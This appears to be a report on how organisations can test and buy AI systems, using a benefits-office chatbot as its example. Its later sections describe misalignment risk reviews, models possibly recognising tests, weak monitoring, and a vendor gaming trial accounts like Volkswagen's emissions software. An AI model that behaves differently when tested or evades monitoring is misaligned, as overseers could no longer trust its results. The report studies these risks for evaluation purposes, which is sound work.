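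The report also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which is a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is and how able each system is at the same time. It separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. In one comparison, a group of language models averaged roughly 83 per cent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The averages did not show that the models' results on the table problems were more consistent from run to run but varied more from one question to the next.

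NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks, and it often gave narrower intervals than simpler calculations. But it requires more assumptions about the data, and someone who can check them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses statistical models of this type to account for repeated runs of the same prompt. The design effect is usually enough for an office testing one assistant on 400 questions.

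### Using an AI model as a judge

Marking is the largest cost in this example, so the office may want a language model to do it. The usual precaution is to check the model's marks against human marks on a sample, but *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that statistical tests on the model's marks can mislead even when the two sets agree well. In one simulation with right-or-wrong marks, the model and the human markers had a kappa of 0.81, which most researchers would call excellent. Tests on the model's marks still found a difference between two equally good systems about 37 per cent of the time, when the rate should have been 5 per cent.

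A judge's mistakes may all be in the same direction. Arawjo gives a simulated example in which a judge that favours long answers scores two versions of a writing-feedback tool out of 25. The briefer version is better, but the judge puts it 0.08 points behind, despite agreeing closely with human markers overall. After a correction based on 15 human-marked items for each version, the briefer version is 1.43 points ahead. At the benefits office, a judge that scored fluent but incomplete Spanish answers too highly could similarly hide the gap between the languages.

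The correction, called prediction-powered inference, estimates the judge's error from people's marks and removes it. Suppose the judge marks 2,000 English answers and approves 97 per cent. Caseworkers mark a random 200 of the 2,000 without seeing the judge's marks.

| | Caseworkers: correct | Caseworkers: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 184 | 10 | 194 |
| Judge: wrong | 2 | 4 | 6 |
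| Total | 186 | 14 | 200 |

The judge approved 97 per cent of this sample and the caseworkers 93 per cent, so the judge's approval rate was 4 percentage points too high. Subtracting 4 points from its score on all 2,000 answers gives a corrected estimate of 93 per cent. This is below the office's target, although the judge's raw score was above it.

The judge and the caseworkers agreed on 188 of the 200 answers, or 94 per cent, but the judge caught only 4 of the 14 wrong ones. To find out how much such a judge is worth, Arawjo uses the squared correlation between its marks and people's marks, which is about 0.17 here. The effective number of human marks is

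human marks ÷ [1 − squared correlation × (1 − human marks ÷ all answers)] = 200 ÷ (1 − 0.17 × 0.9) ≈ 236

The judge's 2,000 marks therefore add about as much precision as 36 extra human marks, which one caseworker could produce in under two hours. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below about 0.2 too poor to use. At 0.4, the 200 human marks combined with the judge's would have given about as much precision as 312 human marks alone.

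The caseworkers must mark a random sample, because the correction fails if they choose the easy answers or only the ones that look suspicious. Anyone who adjusts the judge's instructions should use answers outside that sample, or the judge will seem more accurate than it is. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human marks for each condition, which for this office means each language. That minimum is low for an assistant that is usually right, because 30 English answers would contain only one or two wrong ones, and the office would learn very little about whether the judge can spot them.

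He also advises using a judge only where people would agree substantially with each other, which on the usual scale means a kappa above 0.6. The office's two caseworkers reached 0.51, so they should improve their marking guide before anyone automates the marking. A judge cannot be checked properly against people who disagree about which answers are wrong.

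## Setting thresholds, handling trade-offs and combining results

The benefits office has not yet explained why its assistant must answer 95 per cent of questions correctly rather than 90 or 99.

An office can base a threshold on how well people or software do the job now, the harm an error causes, or how other systems perform. These approaches can lead to different thresholds, so before the test the office should record which one it used and why.

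### Comparison with the present process

Suppose caseworkers currently answer claimants' questions by email. The office could give them the 300 English test questions, mix their answers with the assistant's, and have markers grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the caseworkers get 91 per cent right and the office sets a threshold of 95 per cent, it is requiring higher accuracy from the assistant than it accepts from its staff.

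There can be good reasons to hold an AI system to a higher standard than a person doing the same task. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, note that people may find an AI system's decisions harder to contest. The right standard also depends on the system's role. In their example, software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, should do better than dermatologists if a hospital uses it to replace their yearly checks of high-risk patients. A lower standard may be enough if the software only supplements visits to a general practitioner. A completely new procedure has nothing to be compared with, so someone has to judge directly whether the potential harm is acceptable.

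The office also has to decide which people to compare the assistant with. An average caseworker is a fair comparison for routine questions, but not for difficult ones that staff now pass to a specialist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks evaluators to state how many people took part in a human comparison, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and what resources they had. The assistant would look better against caseworkers who had to answer from memory than against caseworkers who could look up the rules.

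Errors can also differ in kind even when their rates are equal. Ten caseworkers who each misremember a different rule will each mislead a few claimants, but an AI assistant with the wrong savings limit in its database may mislead everyone who asks about savings. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI tools for lawyers, recommends measuring how AI errors differ from human ones and letting users set thresholds for each task.

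The comparison is harder to interpret for the Spanish answers. Suppose Spanish speakers currently use a machine translation of the office's website and get the right information 75 per cent of the time. The assistant's 86 per cent would be an improvement for them, but it is far below 95 per cent and worse than the service English speakers would get. The office could have a Spanish-speaking caseworker check each answer before it goes out. This would take staff time, but the office would not have to choose between leaving Spanish speakers with the machine translation and giving them a less accurate assistant than English speakers get.

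### Working back from the harm

Suppose each question the assistant answers saves the office £2 in staff time, and a wrong answer costs a claimant £40 on average, since most do little damage but a few make someone lose a payment. The savings equal the harm when 2 ÷ 40, or 5 per cent, of the answers are wrong, which gives an accuracy threshold of 95 per cent. If wrong answers about deadlines cost £400 on average, the threshold for those questions is 99.5 per cent.

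This is the lowest threshold the office could defend on these figures, because a system that only just meets it does no net good. The office keeps the savings while claimants bear the losses, which is a reason to set the threshold higher. Some harms are also hard to convert into money. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that weighting errors in this way assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, an ethically controversial assumption.

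For rare harms, the costs also determine how much testing the office needs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind about which of two failure rates is the true one. If *n* independent attempts all fail to cause harm, the result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − higher rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

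Suppose the office thinks it equally likely that attackers can extract personal data in 1 attempt in 100 or in 1 attempt in 200, and that only the lower rate is acceptable. Launching at the higher rate would cost £200,000, and delaying an acceptable system would cost £20,000. The office should then launch only if the odds of the higher rate fall to 1 to 10. The odds started even, and the 300 failed attempts so far have reduced them to about 1 to 4.5. Reaching 1 to 10 would take 458 failed attempts in total, or about 4,600 if both rates were ten times lower. Kaur concludes that when a harm is rare enough, no benchmark of feasible size can provide the evidence needed, so that evidence has to come from something other than clean test results.

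### Comparison with other systems: AILuminate

MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks, sets most of its safety grades by comparison with other systems. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its test for general-purpose chatbots. The test uses prompts designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable responses in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, self-harm and privacy. A group of language models then classifies whether each response violates the rules.

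The grade depends on a reference score. To set it, MLCommons takes the two "accessible" models that do best on the test and uses the worse of their scores. Accessible models have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, so that many people can run them.

| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference score |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score |
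| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference score |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score |

Suppose the reference score is 2 per cent and a chatbot gives violating responses 2.5 per cent of the time. Its ratio is 1.25, so it gets a Good. If better small models then bring the reference score down to 0.8 per cent, the same chatbot, unchanged, has a ratio of about 3.1 and gets a Poor. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and raise the standard over time, so a buyer needs to know when MLCommons awarded a grade. A chatbot could also be unsafe and still get a Good if the best accessible models were all unsafe.

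MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems, most of them built on models from 2024. Four systems earned Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. None earned Excellent, the only grade with an absolute threshold. Mistral Large earned Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output. MLCommons warns that a good grade does not mean a system is "risk free".

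A good grade does not show that a chatbot's answers are correct. The test counts financial or legal advice as a violation if it lacks a disclaimer, but does not check whether the advice is accurate. The benefits assistant could therefore do well while giving every claimant the wrong savings limit. The test also leaves out bias, long conversations and expert attackers. Within its scope, the largest known source of error is the automated marking, which wrongly flags many harmless responses. The uncertainty can span several grades, but the same marking errors also inflate the reference score, which reduces their effect.

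Developers of the most capable models also make relative judgements. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many assess how much risk a model adds to a baseline, but they use different baselines, including human performance and competitors' models. If each developer accepts whatever risk its competitors accept, the overall risk can rise without anyone exceeding their own threshold. Buyers can use relative grades to choose between products, but they also need an absolute minimum.

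### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

An office that sets thresholds for several groups of people may be unable to meet them all. Suppose it uses software to flag claims that may contain a mistake. Two groups make 1,000 claims each, and mistakes are more common in Group 1. In both groups, the software flags 80 per cent of the claims with a mistake and 20 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
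|---|---|---|
| Claims with a mistake | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Correct claims | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged (20%) | 100 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 400 of 500, or 80% | 160 of 320, or 50% |

The software treats people with correct claims the same in both groups, flagging one in five of them. But 80 per cent of flags are right in Group 1, compared with 50 per cent in Group 2. An investigator who knew this would have reason to take flags in Group 2 less seriously.

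The office could make the software stricter about flagging claims in Group 2. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation for what happens next, where *p* is the share of claims with a mistake and *v* is the share of flags that are right:

false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × true positive rate

For flags in Group 2 to be right 80 per cent of the time and still catch 80 per cent of mistakes, the false positive rate has to be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent. Flags would then be equally reliable in both groups, but people with correct claims would be four times as likely to be flagged in Group 1 as in Group 2.

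Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both were correct about the numbers. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, against 39 per cent of white defendants. If high-risk ratings were equally likely to be right for both groups, and the software missed the same share of reoffenders in each, Chouldechova's equation gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

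Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that express a probability. They consider three conditions:

- among people with a given score, the share who are true cases matches the score in each group,
- true cases have the same average score in each group, and
- people who are not true cases also have the same average score in each group.

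A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if true cases are equally common in both groups. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those situations. The proof also applies to human decision-makers, so returning decisions to caseworkers would not remove the conflict.

More accurate software could reduce the conflict, but a larger or better test would only measure it more precisely. The office should also check whether the groups really differ as much as its records suggest, because investigators may have examined Group 1 more closely in the past and so found more of its mistakes.

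Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. If a conflict remains, the choice should therefore be made by whoever is accountable for the decisions, such as the head of the office or an elected council, within the limits of equality law and after hearing from claimants. The vendor and the tester have no authority to choose, but the tester can show how each option would affect 1,000 people in each group.

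The choice should depend heavily on what happens to people who are flagged. If a flag leads to an intrusive investigation, there is a strong case for equalising the burden on people who did nothing wrong, as Amsterdam tried to do. If it leads to an offer of help with the form, missing people who need help is the more serious error, so the office might equalise the true positive rate instead.

### The case for and against a single score

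Evaluators may want to combine results on several characteristics into one trust score. Suppose two systems have these scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Fairness | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Security | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Weighted mean (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.825 | 0.75 |

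The two systems have the same ordinary mean. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, penalises uneven results and puts B slightly ahead. Comparing only each system's lowest score puts B far ahead. If accuracy counts for half the total and security for a fifth, A wins, but swapping those two weights reduces A's score to 0.66 and B wins. A vendor who chose the formula after seeing the scores could make either system look better.

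The scores may not be comparable. A's 0.40 for security might mean it resisted 40 per cent of the attacks in a test. If the testers had included more easy attacks, A might have scored 0.60, and its ordinary mean would have risen to about 0.82 without any improvement in its security.

The argument for a single score is that buyers have to choose one product. If the evaluator doesn't combine the results, each buyer will do it informally, perhaps by looking only at the most prominent number. Ghosh and colleagues want a single overall grade to help non-technical people decide, for example, whether to buy a system. MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) announces plans for a simple risk label for the same audience. Publishing the weights behind a score also lets others see and dispute the priorities, as they can with Artificial Analysis's index, which combines six evaluations of models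 that make decisions.

Even so, an overall grade can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the AILuminate test had 1,000 prompts in each of its 12 categories, and the reference score was 2 per cent in all of them. If a chatbot gave violating responses to 1 per cent of prompts in eleven categories and 10 per cent in privacy, its overall rate would be 1.75 per cent and its overall grade would be Good, but its privacy grade would be Poor. MLCommons also publishes grades for each category, and an office that handles personal data should read those first.

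### A profile with minimum levels

A profile reports each result separately and sets a minimum for each. If the minimum for security were 0.60, System A would fail, however accurate it was. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that separate reporting still requires a value judgement about how strict to be on each property. But it's easier to argue about a requirement to resist at least 60 per cent of attacks than about a weight of 0.2.

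The office also needs a rule for uncertain results. It could accept a result if the whole confidence interval is above the minimum, reject it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise send it for review.

| Property | Minimum | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in English | 95% | 96% (93.1% to 97.7%) | Review |
| Correct answers in Spanish | 95% | 86% (77.9% to 91.5%) | Reject |
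| Resistance to data extraction | No success in 458 attempts | No success in 300 | Keep testing |
| Time to take the assistant offline | 15 minutes at most | 9 minutes in each of five drills | Accept |

The office could let the assistant send some of its English answers directly and have caseworkers check the rest, without waiting for more test results. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a way to decide which answers need checking. The organisation sets a maximum error rate for unchecked answers and a maximum chance of choosing a rule that exceeds that rate. The office could set both limits at 5 per cent. Experts mark answers from a pilot, and the method uses them to compare several possible rules at once. Of the rules that meet the standard, it selects the one expected to let the most answers go out unchecked.

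A long list of minimums will reject some good systems by chance. If a system deserves to pass five independent tests and has a 90 per cent chance of passing each, it will fail at least one about 41 per cent of the time. The office should therefore reserve strict minimums for failures it could not tolerate and use the other results to choose between the remaining systems. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write the visible part of websites, uses a somewhat similar method, requiring an agent's work to meet every mandatory criterion and a set share of the others. Raising that share from 75 to 90 per cent reduced the average pass rate from 58 to 45 per cent, so it's worth reporting whether a slightly different threshold would change a verdict.

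### Rating the evidence as well as the result

Two systems can have the same score even if one was tested thoroughly and the other quickly. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the US national laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos, proposes a way to show the difference. The model has five dimensions: performance characterisation, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability.

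An expert who knows the system defines the user and the task, then rates each dimension as level 1 (not addressed), 2 (basic), 3 (systematic) or 4 (comprehensive). The system must meet all of a level's criteria to reach that level. For performance, level 2 requires a result on a similar task, and level 3 requires a systematic evaluation on the actual task with an estimate of uncertainty. Level 4 also requires evaluators to measure how well people do their work with the system.

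Steinmetz and colleagues demonstrate the model on ChatGPT with GPT-4, used to answer an analyst's questions about nuclear science, and on a set of PhaseNet models, which detect earthquake waves in sensor data.

| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

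ChatGPT did well on public science tests but got only a 2 for performance, because those tests did not focus on nuclear science. PhaseNet got a 3 because researchers had tested it on the Italian earthquake data it was meant for and estimated the uncertainty. It found about 80 per cent of the signals, give or take 5 percentage points. It got only a 1 for bias and robustness, because researchers had measured some bias but not robustness, and level 2 requires both.

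A high level for performance means that people know how well the system performs, not that it performs well. A system could reach level 4 even if thorough tests had shown it to be wrong half the time. The other dimensions are less consistent, because the levels for usability and security partly describe the product itself, such as whether it has a good interface. Adding up the levels would be a mistake for the same reasons as with other trust scores. ChatGPT would get 10 and PhaseNet 8, although there is better evidence about how well PhaseNet performs its task.

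Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria are subjective, and they do not report whether two experts would assign the same levels. The model is still a useful addition to a profile because it can reveal missing tests. The benefits assistant would probably reach level 3 for performance, but only level 1 for bias and robustness. The office has compared English with Spanish but has not yet checked whether the answers stay the same when a claimant rewords a question.

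## Checking a system someone else built

The benefits office could test its assistant closely because it had written the prompt and kept the logs. Suppose the office in the next county wants to buy a finished assistant instead. It won't see the model or the training data, and the vendor's brochure gives a single figure, "97 per cent accurate". The office can question the vendor, test the product, pay someone else to assess it, and use the contract to get evidence after the sale.

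### Asking the supplier

A vendor that documents its product's weaknesses risks losing sales. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that it also reveals them to regulators, competitors and people who might sue. A competitor that keeps quiet avoids these risks. A buyer can weaken the incentive to keep quiet by asking every bidder the same questions and scoring a blank answer as the worst possible one. It can also offer to read sensitive results under a confidentiality agreement.

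The questions could come from "audit cards", a standard summary of the circumstances of an evaluation. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues developed the format in *Audit Cards* (2025) from 25 earlier works and interviews with ten experts. They then scored 20 evaluation reports, published between 2023 and 2025, on advanced AI models. On each subject, a report got 2 for thorough coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for none.

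| Kind of context | What the office could ask the vendor | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluated | Have the testers assessed systems like this before? | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | Which version was it, and was it the model alone or the whole assistant? | 1.25 |
| How they did it | Where did the questions come from, and how many answers were right out of how many? | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Could the testers see the prompt and the rule database, and how long did they have? | 0.35 |
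| Integrity | Who chose the testers, and who paid them? | 0.15 |
| Review | Did anyone else check the method, and who handles corrections? | 1.10 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information about how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and 13 gave none about access and resources. The first omission is partly excusable because many of the reports were by developers on their own models, so readers could guess who paid. But the reports from outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, also scored zero on integrity. Access and resources matter because a finding such as "we found no way to extract personal data" is much weaker evidence after two days of testing than after two months.

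The scores measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, so a careless test can score well if it is reported candidly. An audit card should also include the evaluators' justification for their methods, along with their assumptions and limitations. Eight of the 20 reports stated no assumptions. The brochure's 97 per cent might depend on the assumption that claimants write in full sentences, which the office could quickly disprove from its own emails.

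NIST is working on standard forms for part of this information. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers one draft template for datasets and another for models. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026. It plans to revise the draft again, possibly for the last time, and then submit it as a proposal for an international standard.

The model template includes fields for intended use, design, training, evaluation and maintenance. A supplier has to identify the model precisely enough for a reader to tell whether a given model is the one described. This would help the office match a test report to a version. But the evaluation field is optional, so a supplier can leave out its test results and still conform to the basic template. An annex contains a more demanding default profile, but suppliers may modify or replace it.

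The draft also doesn't cover whole systems. It excludes filters that check a model's output, because Amironesei and Dunietz found too little established practice to standardise. The Center for Democracy & Technology had asked for clearer system-level guidance in comments on an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST's caution is understandable, but a form that describes only the rented model would leave out the vendor's prompt, search and rule database. So the office should ask the vendor for a separate one-page record of those parts.

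### Testing through the product

An office can measure a lot without the vendor's help if it has a trial account running the version on sale. Suppose it collects 450 questions from claimants' emails, removes personal details, sends 300 to the assistant and keeps 150 for later. Caseworkers mark 264 of the 300 answers correct, or 88 per cent. The 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 83.8 to 91.2 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the vendor's 97 per cent. The vendor probably used easier questions or marked more generously, and the office can now ask to see its questions and marking guide.

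The office can also test whether the assistant serves some groups worse, even if the vendor refuses to break down its accuracy figures. For example, it could write 200 questions in two versions, one in standard English and one with mistakes that second-language writers often make. Suppose the assistant answers only the standard version correctly in 12 pairs, only the other version correctly in three, and both or neither correctly in the remaining 185. If the mistakes made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to three would happen by chance about once in 28 tests. The office would have reasonable evidence of a gap in accuracy, estimated at (12 − 3) ÷ 200, or 4.5 percentage points.

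This method works for differences that appear in the text of a question. It can't detect whether people with a disability abandon the assistant more often, because their questions may not reveal the disability.

The office holds back 150 questions because the vendor can read every question that passes through its servers. A dishonest vendor could also give trial accounts better answers than paying customers get. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. If another office already has the assistant on its public page, sending some of the same questions there is an easy way to check for this.

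The office can't tell from the system's answers whether the vendor keeps claimants' messages, who can read them, or whether the vendor has hidden a bad test result. To check claims about these things, it needs documents or an assessor with access to the vendor's records.

### When to pay for an independent assessment

An assessor is worth paying when the important evidence is inside the vendor's company, or when nobody at the office can judge the evidence it has. Suppose an assessment costs £30,000. The office thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the product has a hidden fault that would cost £200,000 to fix after launch, and a 60 per cent chance that the assessor would find such a fault. The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.6 × £200,000, or £12,000, which is less than the fee. If five offices considering the same product split the fee, each pays £6,000, which is less than its expected saving.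 This calculation excludes harm to claimants, which could easily justify the full fee for a system that decides claims.

The office should ask the assessor the audit-card questions as well. It should also agree with the assessor on which claim to test. Otherwise, it may pay for something like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which is based only on the vendor's procedures.

### What METR could and could not see at Anthropic

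An assessment of a much larger risk shows how much an assessor's conclusions depend on access. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risks from its models, which runs to 186 pages according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

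Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument into claims that a reviewer can examine separately. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment present across many situations. The report also lists weaknesses in this argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

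METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training, so a more capable model would weaken the main reason for their verdict.

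Jurkovic and colleagues also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. A favourable verdict from such a review should raise a reader's confidence that the risk is low only a little. Suppose a reader starts out 80 per cent sure. If reviewers would judge the risk to be low in 95 per cent of low-risk cases and 70 per cent of high-risk cases, their verdict would raise the reader's confidence to about 84 per cent. If they would make that judgement in only 10 per cent of high-risk cases, the reader's confidence would rise to about 97 per cent.

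Some examples that outsiders could not see led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to correct the mistake. This is a strong argument for letting assessors see confidential material, even in a short review.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing. After its feedback, Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording and clarified some points but kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers can't tell how many other reviews were never published. But METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected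 a revised public version.

The terms have since changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require that some sensitive findings be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

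In November, METR published a higher-access assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

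The assessors saw far more than they had in October, but readers could check less of their reasoning. The agreement did let METR disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. A benefits office should ask for the same disclosures from any assessor it hires, because otherwise it can't tell a conclusion supported by confidential evidence from an unsupported one.

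The November work also shows that a public summary can mislead without saying anything false. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A buyer who reads "below 5 per cent" in a vendor's summary should likewise ask for the estimate and its interval.

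Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" such risks is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to apply. Cotra prefers the evidence to be public so that others can debate it. Her argument is persuasive for the risks METR examined, but it applies much less to the benefits assistant, because an assessor can compare its answers with legislation.

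### Who pays the assessors, and who checks them

A common objection to private assessment is that assessors will go easy on companies that pay them. METR took no payment for the November work, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Gyges (2026) still concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. The criticism about authority seems the most serious, because METR could fix the other problems by hiring more people and choosing them differently.

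Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups, uses "assurance" to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness. Its paper *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* makes 12 recommendations to policymakers. It calls on them to support outside assessors' access to systems, documents and components, and to develop ways to establish which assessors deserve trust. It also describes assurance as most critical at the system level, which NIST's documentation draft leaves out.

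In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government set out plans to build a profession of assessors, starting with a code of ethics and a skills framework. The plans also include guidance on the information assessors need and an £11 million innovation fund. But even qualified assessors can't make a developer give them access. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar point about the government's own testers in July 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the institute wants a regulator with the power to compel access, because the AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation.

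Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for certification using the economist George Akerlof's 1970 explanation of how a market can fail when buyers can't recognise quality. If half the AI assistants on sale are worth £100,000 to an office and half are worth £40,000, and offices can't tell which are which, offices will pay about £70,000 for any of them. A vendor that spends £80,000 building and testing a good one will lose money and leave the market, unless a credible certificate lets it charge more.

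The certificate they propose would cover results in real use, including benefits as well as the absence of harm. For the assistant, that might mean showing that more claimants receive the money they are due. This is what an office most wants to know, but the certifier would need data from offices that already use the product. The first offices to buy a new product would therefore have to do so without a certificate.

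The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. A company could then no longer pick an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

Good evidence for this idea comes from pollution auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited them. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that assignment alone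 would have been enough. Pollution also has legal limits and standard measuring instruments, which many AI risks lack.

The weak point of the American proposal is that it is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad report can stay out. Large buyers could partly fix this by refusing to buy from companies that don't take part.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would check the assessor | Access the assessor would need |
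|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Clients pay commercial assessors; public investment supports the wider field | Mechanisms that policymakers still have to develop | System, documents and components, including after launch |
| UK roadmap | Mainly clients, with some public money for innovation | A future profession with its own standards | Whatever the developer agrees to, with guidance on good practice |
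| Certification | Usually the company that wants the certificate | An accreditation body, if AI follows other industries | Data on results in real use |
| Clearinghouse | AI companies that opt in | The federal clearinghouse | The model before release |

Certificates also go out of date. If a vendor updates its model every month, a three-year certificate spans 36 versions, and the assessor may have tested only one. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than a single check when a model comes out. Periodic assessments suit risks that depend on a company's habits, such as poor monitoring, but they won't show that this month's update has made the model's Spanish answers worse. Audit cards are a partial remedy because evaluators use them to state what would make their result obsolete, such as further training or a new component. A certificate could lapse automatically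 when one of those changes occurs.

Outside assessments are a heavier burden for small firms. A £30,000 assessment costs a tenth of a vendor's yearly sales if it sells £300,000 worth of software, but only a thousandth if it sells £30 million. If every buyer demanded one, the smaller vendor might drop out even if its assistant was better. Buyers can reduce the burden by demanding outside assessments only for high-risk uses and by accepting one another's results. For a low-risk product, the office can use its own 300 questions, which cost the vendor almost nothing.

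### What to write into the contract

An office has the most influence over a vendor just before it signs. These terms would let it keep checking the assistant afterwards.

| Term | What the vendor agrees to | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Give 30 days' notice before changing the model, prompt, search or filters, and run both versions in the meantime | A test report that describes last month's assistant |
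| Logs | Keep each question and answer for a year, with the version number and the rule the assistant retrieved | Complaints that nobody can trace |
| Right to test | Provide a test account identical to the live product, for staff or an outside assessor | Tests that need the vendor's permission each time |
| Right to share | Let the office publish results and give them to other public bodies | Every office paying for the same test |
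| Remedy | Repair the product, or release the office without penalty, if it falls below an agreed score | A bad result with no consequences |

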